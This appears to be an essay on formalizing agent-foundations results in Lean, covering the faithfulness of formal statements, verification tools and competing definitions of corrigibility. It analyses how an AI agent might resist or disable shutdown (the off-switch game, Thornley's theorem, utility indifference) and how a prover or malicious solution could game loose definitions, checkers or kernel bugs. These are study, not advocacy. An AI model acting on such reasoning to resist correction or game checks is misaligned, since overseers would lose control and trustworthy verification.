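This is learning theory, not agent foundations. It concerns how networks fit data, and its definitions and proof had been in the literature for decades. The project is good evidence of how much work it takes to formalize a deep theorem with a detailed plan, but it offers little guidance on formalizing a new idea about agents.

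People can also write Lean code without showing anyone else a plan. In December 2026 the mathematicians Bhatt and Kollár released 4.5 million lines that an anonymous person had sent them (*Resolutions*, 2026). The code proves resolution of singularities in positive and mixed characteristic, which Hironaka's theorem doesn't cover. Learning theory doesn't need this result. The code took several days to compile, and a language model wrote summaries of some of the results, which Bhatt and Kollár had only glanced at.

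### Smaller projects and broader libraries

Several other projects formalize game theory. *GameTheory (Lean 4)* covers several ways of describing a game, including multi-agent influence diagrams, which show what each agent knows, decides and values. It defines concepts such as Nash equilibrium once, for a general kind of game, and connects each description to that definition. Agent foundations could use a similar design for its competing definitions of an agent.

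*Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* describes a smaller project, with 56 declarations. Automatic tests check which axioms each declaration uses, and the code marks where the argument relies on an outside assumption that nobody has proved in Lean.

*Applied Modeling Lib* relies more on AI than the Zürich project does. A language model writes both the definitions and the proofs, and people review how well the Lean code matches each paper. The library contains 38 fully formalized papers and almost 2.4 million lines, and its shared code includes an area on alignment. Most of its other subjects, such as markets, queueing and recommendations, are further from agent foundations.

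### What limited these projects

The table compares the four main projects. The last column gives the task that seems to have limited each one most.

| Project | Who designed the statements or plan | Who wrote the proofs | Time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source game theory, Duclaux and colleagues | people | mostly AI | about two months | missing theory, then an open problem |
| Aumann's theorem, Axiom Math | not given | AI, with cleaning by hand | not given | probably cleaning up |
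| Reinforcement learning, Zhang | one person | one person, with AI help | three months, part-time | statements and framework |
| Hironaka's theorem, Resolution | one person and AI | AI | about a week | missing theory |

Theory missing from the libraries was the most common obstacle, but in 2026 it no longer stopped anyone. In the Zürich project, a library that already contained the bounded Löb theorem's supporting result would have saved 60% of the code. It would have saved a smaller share of the time, since the team worked on that result on only five of the 23 days on which it recorded changes. This is a rough measure of effort, but it suggests that most of the work went into the outcomes of the matches, the definitions and the final audit.

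Weak provers limited these projects less. The Zürich pipeline failed on five of its 45 theorems, all of which people had already proved. Zhang found the 2025 models unreliable, but they are now out of date. Settling the nine undecided matches would require a prover that can answer an open question about proof length.

Four projects are too few to estimate how often each obstacle occurs, and they aren't a random sample, because people tend to publish the projects they finish. Axiom Math and Resolution also have an interest in showing that AI can do this work, and each company reported its own results. All the failures described here, including Chevallier's unfinished proof, occurred in projects that achieved their main aim.

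The sample is weakest as evidence about definitions. All four teams started with mathematics that was already stated fairly precisely, and a researcher who is still unsure what corrigibility means is unlikely to begin a Lean project on it. None of the projects deals with corrigibility, logical induction, AIXI or infra-Bayesianism (a theory of how agents can learn and decide when no model they can consider is exactly right). Their success shows that teams can now build a good deal of missing theory once definitions are settled, but not how many ideas in agent foundations have settled definitions.

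## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A definition that is settled on paper can still be translated into Lean incorrectly. When the Zürich team wrote DupocBot in Lean, the kernel checked every step of their proofs about it, but it could not check whether the code describes the program that Critch, Dennis and Russell had in mind, because their description is in English.

Lean's kernel treats a definition as an abbreviation. It checks that the definition is well-formed, then replaces the name with the definition's contents wherever a proof needs them. The choice of name doesn't affect which proofs the kernel accepts. If an author defines a chessboard and names it `Agent`, Lean will accept a valid proof about chessboards as a proof about `Agent`.

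Trying to prove a formal statement exposes some mistakes in it. In a November 2026 post on Xena, Buzzard gives a plausible Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that does not exclude zero. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No prover can prove it, and somebody will eventually ask why.

Mistakes that make a theorem too easy are more dangerous, because the proof succeeds. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set, such as the interval from 0 to 1, has a maximum, meaning that at one point x the function is at least as large as at every point y. If an author swaps the quantifiers, the statement becomes that for every y there is an x where the function is at least as large as at y, which is trivially true because x can be y itself.

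### A policy that never acts

The same can happen in agent theory. Suppose an author wants to prove that a safe policy always exists, where a policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. To allow for ties, the author lets a policy permit several actions in each state:

```
def Policy (State Action : Type) := State → Action → Prop

def Safe {State Action : Type} (harmful : State → Action → Prop)
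    (π : Policy State Action) : Prop :=
  ∀ s a, π s a → ¬ harmful s a

theorem exists_safe {State Action : Type}
    (harmful : State → Action → Prop) :
    ∃ π : Policy State Action, Safe harmful π :=
  ⟨fun _ _ => False, fun _ _ h => False.elim h⟩
```

`Prop` is Lean's type of statements, so `π s a` is the statement that policy π permits action a in state s. A policy is safe if it permits no harmful action in any state. The theorem is that a safe policy exists whatever the harmful actions are.

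The policy in the last line, `fun _ _ => False`, permits nothing, so it never permits anything harmful. The proof is valid and depends on no axioms, but we learn nothing from the theorem about agents that have to act.

A sanity lemma would expose the problem. This is a simple fact that ought to follow from a definition if the definition is right. Here, every policy should permit at least one action in every state:

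```
theorem can_act {State Action : Type}
    (π : Policy State Action) (s : State) : ∃ a, π s a := sorry
```

Nobody can replace this `sorry` with a proof, because the policy that permits nothing is a counterexample. The author can repair the definition by adding the lemma to it, but the original theorem then becomes false, since there may be a state in which every action is harmful. To make the theorem provable, the author has to assume that every state has a harmless action. The theorem depends entirely on this assumption, and the first definition hid the need for it.

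*SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) turned a stricter version of this idea into an automatic test. For the intended theorem "if A, then B and C", the "shadows" are "if A, then B" and "if A, then C". Lean checks that an AI's version of the theorem implies each shadow, which catches missing conclusions and extra assumptions. It then checks that the shadows together imply the AI's version, which catches extra conclusions and missing assumptions. The test needs an expert who already knows the intended theorem, so it suits benchmarks better than new research.

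### How often AI gets the statement wrong

The table shows results from two 2026 studies. The AI only had to translate the statement, except in the first row, where it also had to write the proof.

| System | Material | Compiled | Accepted as having the right meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 with proving tools | 178 postgraduate and research problems | 61.8% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with tools | 227 statements from university textbooks | 87.2% | 57.7% |
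| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | the same 227 | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | the same 227 | 96.0% | 83.3% |

The first row comes from Han and colleagues. Experts read the compiling outputs of six similar set-ups and found that only 17.8% had the intended meaning, so an overly strict test does not explain the low score. On ProofNet, a set of shorter undergraduate problems, the compile rate exceeded the pass rate by an average of only 2.1 percentage points. Most ProofNet problems have a single conclusion, and their reference solutions need no extra definitions or lemmas, whereas those in ShadowBench need 4.5 on average. ShadowBench's mathematics is also harder, so the extra definitions and lemmas may explain only part of the difference.

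The other rows come from *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026). People reviewed the 67 translations by GPT-5.2 that compiled but were rejected by the automatic judges, and confirmed errors in 54. One of the 54 translates a textbook theorem that a non-empty set of invertible matrices contains the identity if it is closed under products and inverses. The translation left out the condition that the matrices are invertible. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the translation but does not contain the identity.

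Tools that help an AI write valid Lean can also hide this kind of error. Access to Lean's error messages raised the share of GPT-5.2's translations that compiled by 49 percentage points, but the judges rejected nearly half of the additional compiling translations. An AI that keeps changing a statement until it compiles may also change what the statement means.

Newer models do much better. The judge, the older GPT-5.2, rejected 54 outputs from GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, but a closer review found translation errors in only 4 of them and attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by the judge. However, Opus 5.5 did part of this review, nobody reviewed the accepted outputs, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

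Other results vary just as widely. *The Faithfulness Gap* reports that 19% of an AI's translations in graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. For *M2F* (2026), a system that formalizes whole books and papers, an expert read every textbook statement used as a proof target and found none that needed editing. A single error rate means little when results differ this much. The rate depends on the model, the length of the statement and how much the author has to define.

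Human experts make mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing Lean statements for the main results of 50 papers from a leading journal. They reviewed every statement by hand, then asked AI models to look for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50, and found that in another seven the published theorem itself lacked a condition, usually a trivial one. Browning and colleagues also report that Formal Conjectures, a Google DeepMind collection of 3,604 Lean statements, had merged 511 corrections by October 2026.

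### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard's post proposes four questions to ask when someone claims that Lean has checked a theorem:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second kernel agree?

Only the first requires mathematical judgement, and Buzzard applied it to a large release. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 AI-written mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and some of the formalizations were apparently unfinished when it published them.

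Much of the reading for the rest remains to be done. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) said that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that people had still not answered all four questions for many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect failures. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

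Checking a formal statement can take a lot of work. Axiom Math has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom could prove it. The proof is good evidence that the definitions don't leave out one of the groups, because that would make the theorem false. It is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, which would make the theorem easier to prove.

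*The Footprint Moved*, from the small website Artificial Wasteland, applied the four questions to the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

### Differences between the paper and the code

Even if the formal version of the main theorem matches the paper's, its proof may differ. Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code. A lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean result needs m + 5, so it is weaker. A bound involving the fluid's pressure also differs in both its statement and its proof.

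They accept that Lean proves the theorem and do not claim that the paper is wrong. They also gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true inequality, based on the incorrect factorization x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who checked only that the code compiled would have thought the original proof was fine.

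Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of the Lean proof with the published literature. Some intermediate results in the proof use different definitions from the papers, but none of these differences revealed an error in the proof or the papers.

How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes the Lean statement, the theorem in the paper and the advertised achievement. In agent foundations, the advertised achievement can be the furthest from the Lean statement. For example, someone could advertise the policy theorem above as a proof that safe agents are always possible.

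Audits can also go wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a case in which software used to extract text from a PDF made one of OpenAI's proofs appear to contain an error. The software had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success.

### What the checking tools guarantee

Reviewers can automate most of Buzzard's last three questions. The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* describes the procedure:

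1. A person freezes the challenge file, which contains the target theorem and its definitions, so that the prover cannot change it.
2. Comparator compiles the challenge and the prover's solution separately, in a sandbox that limits which files the code can change.
3. It checks that everything the theorem's statement depends on is the same in both. A solution that secretly redefined `Policy` would fail here, even if its theorem looked identical.
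4. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms the person has permitted.
5. It sends the proof to Lean's kernel and, if the user wants, to nanoda, a separate kernel written by someone else in another programming language.

The person must be able to trust the challenge file and everything it imports. They also must not have compiled the solution beforehand, because malicious code in it could have altered the challenge. The table shows what a human reader must still check with each tool.

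| Tool | What it guarantees | What a person still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen statement file | the target did not change during the proof | whether the target and its definitions are right |
| Comparator | the solution proves exactly that target, with only the permitted axioms | the same, plus any definition the prover had to supply |
| Second kernel | a bug in one kernel is not enough to let a false proof through | the meaning of the statement |
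| Axiom list | the proof contains no hidden `sorry` or extra axiom | assumptions written into the theorem or its definitions |

All four tools would approve the theorem about policies if the challenge file contained the careless definition. Leaving the definition blank for the prover to fill in would be worse. Lean's documentation gives the example of a challenge to decide the Riemann hypothesis. The prover is supposed to answer "true" or "false" and prove that the answer is equivalent to the hypothesis, but it could give the hypothesis itself as the answer, which would make the proof trivial. The documentation therefore requires a further check, by a person or another program, whenever a prover supplies a definition. A prover asked to find a definition of "corrigible" that satisfies a list of theorems could cheat in the same way.

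Axiom lists similarly don't show when an author has assumed the conclusion as a condition of the theorem, so someone still has to do the "assumption accounting" that Axiom Math tried on Aumann's theorem. The list can also change even if the theorem stays the same. Artificial Wasteland found that a one-line theorem gained an axiom in a newer version of Lean because Lean had found a different proof of a background fact.

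The July 2026 kernel bug shows why a second kernel is useful. According to Lean (2026) release notes, an attacker could exploit the bug even through Comparator. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture also got past a week-old version of nanoda, but only by using an unrelated bug there. de Moura concludes that independent kernels still work as a safeguard if users keep them up to date. Comparator's public website now runs nanoda by default. The September release notes from Lean (2026) list three more kernel bugs, which AI testing found and the developers fixed. These bugs matter, but the mistakes in 11 of 50 expert-written statements suggest that wrong statements are a much more common problem.

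### Code that compiled before anyone had read it

When Bhatt and Kollár posted the anonymous 4.5-million-line proof on resolution of singularities on 6 December 2026, they did not guarantee that the AI-written summaries matched the code. The code compiled, but at that point the public had no reliable account of what it proved.

The Lean community answered much of the first question within two days. According to 凤凰网's *62年菲奖级难题“奇点消解”突破！450万行神秘代码，已通过验证* (2026), a Chinese news report of 8 December, Riccardo Brasca connected the code to the statement of the problem in Formal Conjectures and found that it proved the statement without extra conditions. Others confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, rebuilt everything on a clean machine in under nine hours, and ran Comparator successfully. Checks with independent kernels had not finished.

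Nobody had yet understood the proof, and about 1.5 million of its lines turned out to be unused, but neither fact makes the theorem less certain. The volunteers could work so fast because they only had to match the code to a statement in a public collection. That collection has needed hundreds of corrections, so someone still has to read the statement and its definitions carefully.

### Why agent theory may be harder to check

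Agent foundations has few statements that everyone accepts. Thousands of theorems depend on Mathlib's definition of a prime number, so people would have noticed a mistake in it long ago. A new definition of a corrigible agent has not been tested by this kind of use, and few people know both Lean and the theory well enough to check it. Browning and colleagues wrote to a paper's authors when it was unclear, but asking an author helps less if the author has not decided what the term should mean.

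Many theorems about agents are claims that something good exists or that something bad never happens. A careless definition often makes such a theorem easier to prove, for example by allowing a policy that never acts. A prover trained to find proofs will use this loophole, and its success then looks like confirmation of the intended theorem.

AI reviewers can help, as they did with the *Annals* statements. But *M2F* uses their verdicts only to sort cases for a human expert, because the AI that reviews a statement may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote it. Axiom Math divides its library of the Stacks Project into code that a person has checked against the text and code that nobody has reviewed yet. A library of agent theory could divide its definitions the same way.

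The best reply to these worries is that the statements are often short. The definition of exploitation in logical induction takes a few lines of Lean, compared with 5,600 lines of definitions for the classification of finite simple groups. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites Kallel and El Louadi's work on another set of AI-written results, in which the statements a person had to audit were a small fraction of the checked proof. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor say in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that learning to read Lean takes far less time than learning to write proofs in it.

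This reply works well for theorems whose background is already in a trusted library. It works less well for DupocBot, because a reader would also have to check the formal proof system and the measure of proof length that its behaviour depends on. Even a one-line definition can be wrong, as `Policy` is. In a reply to Buran (2026), in *Autoformalization at scale*, Rothgang wrote that definitions need "human review and experimentation", and sanity lemmas are an easy way to experiment. An author could publish a few with every definition, along with one example that should satisfy the definition and one that should not.

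The field could also train more people to read formal statements. Liehr and colleagues taught people in their own area of mathematics with a simple exercise. It was to ask an AI for two Lean versions of a theorem, one correct and one with a subtle error, and then try to tell which was which.

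## Whether agent foundations has definitions ready to formalize

Sanity lemmas and careful reading help only if the author knows what a definition is meant to capture. Some researchers think that authors in agent foundations often don't. They expect better libraries and provers to add few theorems, because the field has too few agreed definitions and conjectures to work on. The evidence is mostly researchers' judgement of their own field, so its weight depends on who they are and which part of the field they mean.

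### What researchers think

One mathematician who holds this view has still asked donors for between $7,000 and $30,000 to formalize existing mathematics from AI safety, including quantilizers and logical induction. A person would write the definitions, statements and sanity lemmas by hand, and AI would write most of the proofs. The mathematician concedes that theoretical AI safety currently needs good definitions and conjectures more than proofs, and that the hard part is turning philosophical questions into mathematical ones. This concession carries some weight because it weakens the case for the project. The smaller budget also shows that the mathematician expects most of the work to be done by a person, since $3,000 of the $3,500 a month would pay for the mathematician's time and $200 would pay for AI.

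In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair, who works in the field, compares agent foundations to the study of computation in Alan Turing's time. Once Turing found the right definition of computation, people could prove important results about it without experiments. Altair expects similarly natural concepts to exist for corrigible agents and for powerful optimizers that don't keep making themselves more powerful. On this view, finding the definition is a large part of the research, and most of the theorems come later.

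The highest-rated reply came from an anonymous commenter who does not work on AI safety. The commenter suspects that computation is unusually easy to define neatly and sees no reason to assume the same of agency. The commenter also thinks researchers should test their theories on people and current AI systems, which are agents to some extent. Another commenter, aysja, answered that philosophical and mathematical thinking has produced many basic scientific concepts, including information theory and Turing machines. The two commenters disagree about how to find good definitions, but nobody in this exchange argues that the field already has all the definitions it needs.

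In *We are confused about agency* (2026), Cole Wyeth, who is deeply involved in agent foundations, is about 65% confident that "confusion" is the wrong word for researchers' problem. Wyeth thinks that statistics, economics, game theory and other fields that already study agency very likely supply most of the necessary concepts. Wyeth compares agency to life, which takes many forms that share some general principles. Wyeth makes an exception for corrigibility, asking what it means for one system to reliably allow another to correct it.

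One commenter objected that the standard theory, in which agents maximize expected utility, has enough anomalies to suggest that a much better theory has yet to be found. Wyeth doubts that a single elegant theory exists for agents with limited computing power. If Wyeth is right, researchers can formalize much of the field now and expect the work to last. If the commenter is right, the theorems will still be true but may be about concepts that researchers later abandon.

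Quinn Dougherty, who writes the newsletter *AI security via formal methods*, has broader doubts about formal proof in alignment. Verifying software means proving that a program meets a specification, and Dougherty thinks the gap between the specification and the world is the greater danger. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* similarly argues that a proof of correctness does not guarantee that the specification fits the world. This is a serious objection to claims that a real AI system is provably safe, but not to formalizing a theorem about idealized agents. Dougherty also expects proof assistants to be of little help to agent foundations, because its researchers care more about understanding a proof than about having a machine check it.

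These are the opinions of a few people, mostly from one online community. They agree more about corrigibility than about agency in general, so corrigibility is a good test case.

### Competing definitions of corrigibility

*Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, sets out the problem and gives an informal description of a corrigible agent, which Thorstad quotes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). In this description, the agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures and, as it changes, preserves the programmers' ability to correct it.

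Words like "manipulate" have no agreed mathematical meaning, so later work mostly uses narrower requirements about shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists five requirements that go back to Soares and colleagues and describes a version by Carey and Everitt. Thorstad gives a version by the philosopher Elliott Thornley and proposes another.

| Version | What the agent must do | May it cause its own shutdown? |
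|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | obey a shutdown button, not prevent a press, make any new agents corrigible, otherwise pursue its goal | no |
| Thornley | obey the button, not try to prevent a press, otherwise pursue its goals competently | no |
| Carey and Everitt | obey shutdown requests, keep people informed enough to make them, ensure that shutdown does no harm | not specified |
| Thorstad | obey shutdown requests in certain circumstances, not try to prevent them, otherwise pursue its goals competently | yes |

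Thorstad allows an agent to cause its own shutdown because encouraging people to turn it off may be good when its actions would lead to catastrophe. A theorem about one version of the definition may be false for another.

Soares and colleagues also examined a mathematical proposal called utility indifference. The agent has a normal goal N and a shutdown goal S, which takes over if someone presses the button. An agent that expects to score more on N than on S has a reason to prevent the press. To remove that reason, the proposal adds a bonus to the agent's score whenever someone presses the button. In a simple version, the bonus for an action a is

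bonus(a) = E[N | a, no press] − E[S | a, press].

If p is the probability of a press after action a, the agent's expected score is

(1 − p) E[N | a, no press] + p (E[S | a, press] + bonus(a)) = E[N | a, no press].

The probability p no longer appears, so the agent gains nothing by changing p alone. But it also has no reason to repair a broken button, though the informal description requires it to.

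Oddly, the formula can also lead the agent to choose a plan that will probably fail. Suppose a risky plan is worth 10 if it succeeds but fails nine times out of ten, and people press the button whenever it fails. A cautious plan is certain to be worth 5, and nobody would press the button if the agent chose it. The agent compares only the outcomes in which nobody presses the button, so it values the risky plan at 10 and chooses it.

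The algebra is correct, and Lean would accept it, but the formula specifies the wrong quantity for the agent to maximize. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal they examined had been shown to meet all their requirements.

### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell took a different approach in a 2017 paper on what they called the off-switch game. An AI agent can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Let U be the value of the action to the person. The agent doesn't know U, but in the simplest case the person does and allows the action only if U is positive. Acting is then worth E[U], switching off is worth 0, and deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The core result is that deferring is never worse than either alternative:

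E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The proof uses the fact that max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0. Averaging preserves both inequalities, so E[max(U, 0)] is at least E[U] and at least 0.

For example, suppose that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person blocks the action when it would do harm.

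With finitely many possibilities, the Lean version takes only a few lines:

```
theorem defer_is_best {Ω : Type} [Fintype Ω] (p U : Ω → ℝ)
    (hp : ∀ ω, 0 ≤ p ω) :
    max (∑ ω, p ω * U ω) 0 ≤ ∑ ω, p ω * max (U ω) 0 := by
  apply max_le
  · exact Finset.sum_le_sum fun ω _ =>
      mul_le_mul_of_nonneg_left (le_max_left _ _) (hp ω)
  · exact Finset.sum_nonneg fun ω _ =>
      mul_nonneg (hp ω) (le_max_right _ _)
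```

Here `Ω` is the finite set of possibilities, `p ω` is the probability of possibility ω, and `∑ ω` sums over all of them. Mathlib supplies every lemma the proof uses. The theorem's statement contains no people, agents or switches, and it doesn't require the probabilities to add up to 1.

The dispute is over whether the assumptions capture corrigibility. One assumption is that the person never makes a mistake. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring in the example is worth 6 − 10e. Acting is worth 2, so the agent does better by ignoring the person once e exceeds 0.4. If the agent becomes 99% sure that U is +10, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10e, so the agent does better by ignoring the person once e exceeds 0.01. In this example, the agent defers only while the person's error rate is lower than the agent's estimate of the probability that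 the action is harmful. Under Soares and colleagues' requirements, an agent that resists shutdown whenever it is confident in its own judgment is not corrigible.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes a further condition, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also pointed out. If the agent can learn about U another way, it may prefer to disable its off-switch, learn, and only then decide. The paper also conjectures that AI agents will usually have settled goals rather than uncertainty about what people want. If an agent is certain that U is +10 and the person makes no mistakes, acting and deferring are both worth 10 to it, so it has no positive reason to keep the switch. *Corrigibility Transformation* adds that the result applies only to an agent already trying to maximize a person's utility, and nobody knows how to build one reliably.

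### Theorems about resisting shutdown

Thornley's theorem suggests the opposite. In the version that Thorstad describes, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to press it. Suppose the agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 0. If the chance of a press is 50% when the agent leaves the button alone, 10% when it tries to prevent a press, and 90% when it tries to press the button, the expected values are 5, 9 and 1, so the agent tries to prevent a press. An agent that preferred shutting down would try to press the button.

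Thornley proves this without assigning numbers to outcomes. The theorem uses six assumptions, most of them standard in decision theory. For example, the agent's preferences are transitive, and it prefers a higher chance of a better outcome. The most contested assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

Thorstad accepts the proof but thinks the model leaves out an important factor, the effect a request can have on an agent's preferences. Thorstad's dog would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but it drops them when asked. Likewise, an agent may prefer to stay on, yet prefer shutting down to disobeying a request. The request is also evidence that staying on may do harm, and the off-switch game relies on this reasoning. An agent that cares about obeying such requests does not satisfy the contested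 assumption.

Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to be averse to interfering with its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that such training is necessary only if the agent would otherwise cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop, and that Thornley's theorem doesn't show it would. A prover can confirm that the theorem's conclusion follows from its six assumptions, but not that future AI systems will satisfy them.

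The same is true of a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They consider an agent in a situation unlike any in its training, where it can shut down or move to states it can keep returning to. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and one of those other states makes shutdown a worse choice, provided the agent cares enough about the future. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data, so adding more states the agent can keep returning to makes shutdown less likely. Thorstad objects that AI systems generalize from experience, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one.

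Thornley's own solution is to give agents no preference between histories of different lengths, so that they have no reason to delay shutdown. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained such agents to collect coins in simple grid worlds. Their measure of usefulness compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of the same length. Suppose an agent can choose between a short game with one coin and a long game with nine, and always collects every coin. It averages nine coins if it always chooses the long game and five if it chooses at random, but gets a perfect score for usefulness either way. Thorstad regards the lost coins as something given up for safety, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of "useful". *Corrigibility Transformation* criticizes Thornley's proposal because the agent treats even a tiny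 chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain.

Two other results seem to contradict each other. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent that maximizes a single reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria throughout a certain class of environments. In these environments, an agent earns no reward after shutting down, while some states that people consider catastrophic earn a positive reward. The paper proposes using several rewards instead, with safety ranked above the task. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to modify any goal so that it meets four of the five criteria, and an extension that addresses the remaining one.

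Both results may be correct if they make different assumptions about rewards and environments. Stating both in Lean with shared definitions would show exactly where they differ. Researchers could do this without first agreeing on what corrigibility is.

### Using AI to test definitions

The last example suggests that formalization doesn't have to wait for good definitions, because researchers can also use it to find them. They can write down a candidate definition, use a strong prover to derive its consequences, and revise the definition when those consequences look wrong.

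Suppose someone proposes that an agent is corrigible if none of its actions makes people less likely to press the shutdown button. An agent that does nothing satisfies this definition, but one that fixes a fault in itself violates it, because people now have less reason to press the button. With a formal model of the agent and the button, a prover could probably find both examples quickly. But a person still has to decide that fixing a fault should not count as resisting shutdown. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) recommends that AI oversight in general be divided this way, with a person checking the question that the verifier's answer addresses.

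People already test definitions by deriving their consequences. In a 2023 post listed in LessWrong's *Agent foundations* index, David Matolcsi argued that infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to a "monotonicity principle", which he considered a problem for the theory. A prover that derived such consequences in hours could greatly speed up this work.

Formalizing can also expose hidden assumptions. One commenter on Dougherty's arguments proposed a table listing every assumption each approach to alignment needs, so that researchers could compare the approaches and replace weak assumptions with better ones. Dougherty pointed out that formal methods don't check whether the assumptions they are given are true. They may not reveal those assumptions either if the model is too simple. The Lean theorem above has no explicit condition that the person makes no mistakes, because `max (U ω) 0` already builds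 that in. If a separate function represented the person's decision, proving the theorem would require a condition on how good the decisions are.

Two examples from nearby work are encouraging. The Zürich team found a mistake in the 2022 paper on program games, and ProofLoom repaired its own definitions. But in both cases, published work had already described the main objects fairly precisely.

There is less evidence from agent foundations itself. In a March 2026 discussion, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, one researcher reported that language models worked best as an improved search engine. They could occasionally finish a conceptually simple but technically dense proof, but for anything novel they were almost always useless, producing relevant-sounding words that made no sense together. Another reply, to a later question about the newer models Fable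 and Sol, was that the "jury's still out", although they were better at what earlier models already did fairly well. This is one team's experience, and stronger models have come out since.

*Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory*, a post from October 2026, gives a more positive example. It studies agents that end up in bad equilibria with their own future or counterfactual selves. It describes these equilibria with new definitions that vary the one-shot deviation principle, which checks whether a player could gain by changing a single move in a strategy. The author developed the mathematics with substantial help from AI. This shows that AI can help work out a new concept, but not that it can tell which concepts are worth defining. There seems to be no published case yet in which AI refuted a proposed definition of corrigibility.

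### Which parts are ready

Some results in agent foundations are much closer to ready for formalization than others. Researchers can already formalize many of the results from logic, decision theory and learning theory without settling what an agent is.

| Area | Ready to formalize | Not settled |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Löb's theorem, self-trust, cooperation between FairBots | the best model of agents that reason about each other with limited time |
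| Decision theory and games | expected utility, Nash equilibria, quantilizers, the off-switch inequality | a general theory of agents with limited computing power |
| Learning theory | Q-learning, Solomonoff induction, AIXI, logical induction | what it means for people to be able to read what an AI has learned |
| Shutdown | Thornley's theorem, utility indifference | which assumptions describe a corrigible agent |
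| Broader alignment | results that state their own definitions of safety | what counts as manipulation, and what makes an AI system safe |

Zhang's theorem on Q-learning was ready to formalize because the algorithm and the meaning of convergence were already standard. Wyeth thinks researchers also have reasonably good concepts for discussing self-improving agents, including logical induction, but lack concepts for corrigibility and for communication between people and AI. These two topics are closer to the practical problem of making AI safe than most of the results that are ready to formalize.

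A library could still include corrigibility by keeping several definitions and proving how they relate. For example, suppose that every shutdown request is a press of the button. Then an agent that meets Thornley's two requirements about the button also meets Thorstad's two about requests. The reverse is false because an agent that presses its own button can meet Thorstad's requirements but not Thornley's. To state this in Lean, an author would first have to define what it means for an agent to "try" to prevent a press, which neither list does.
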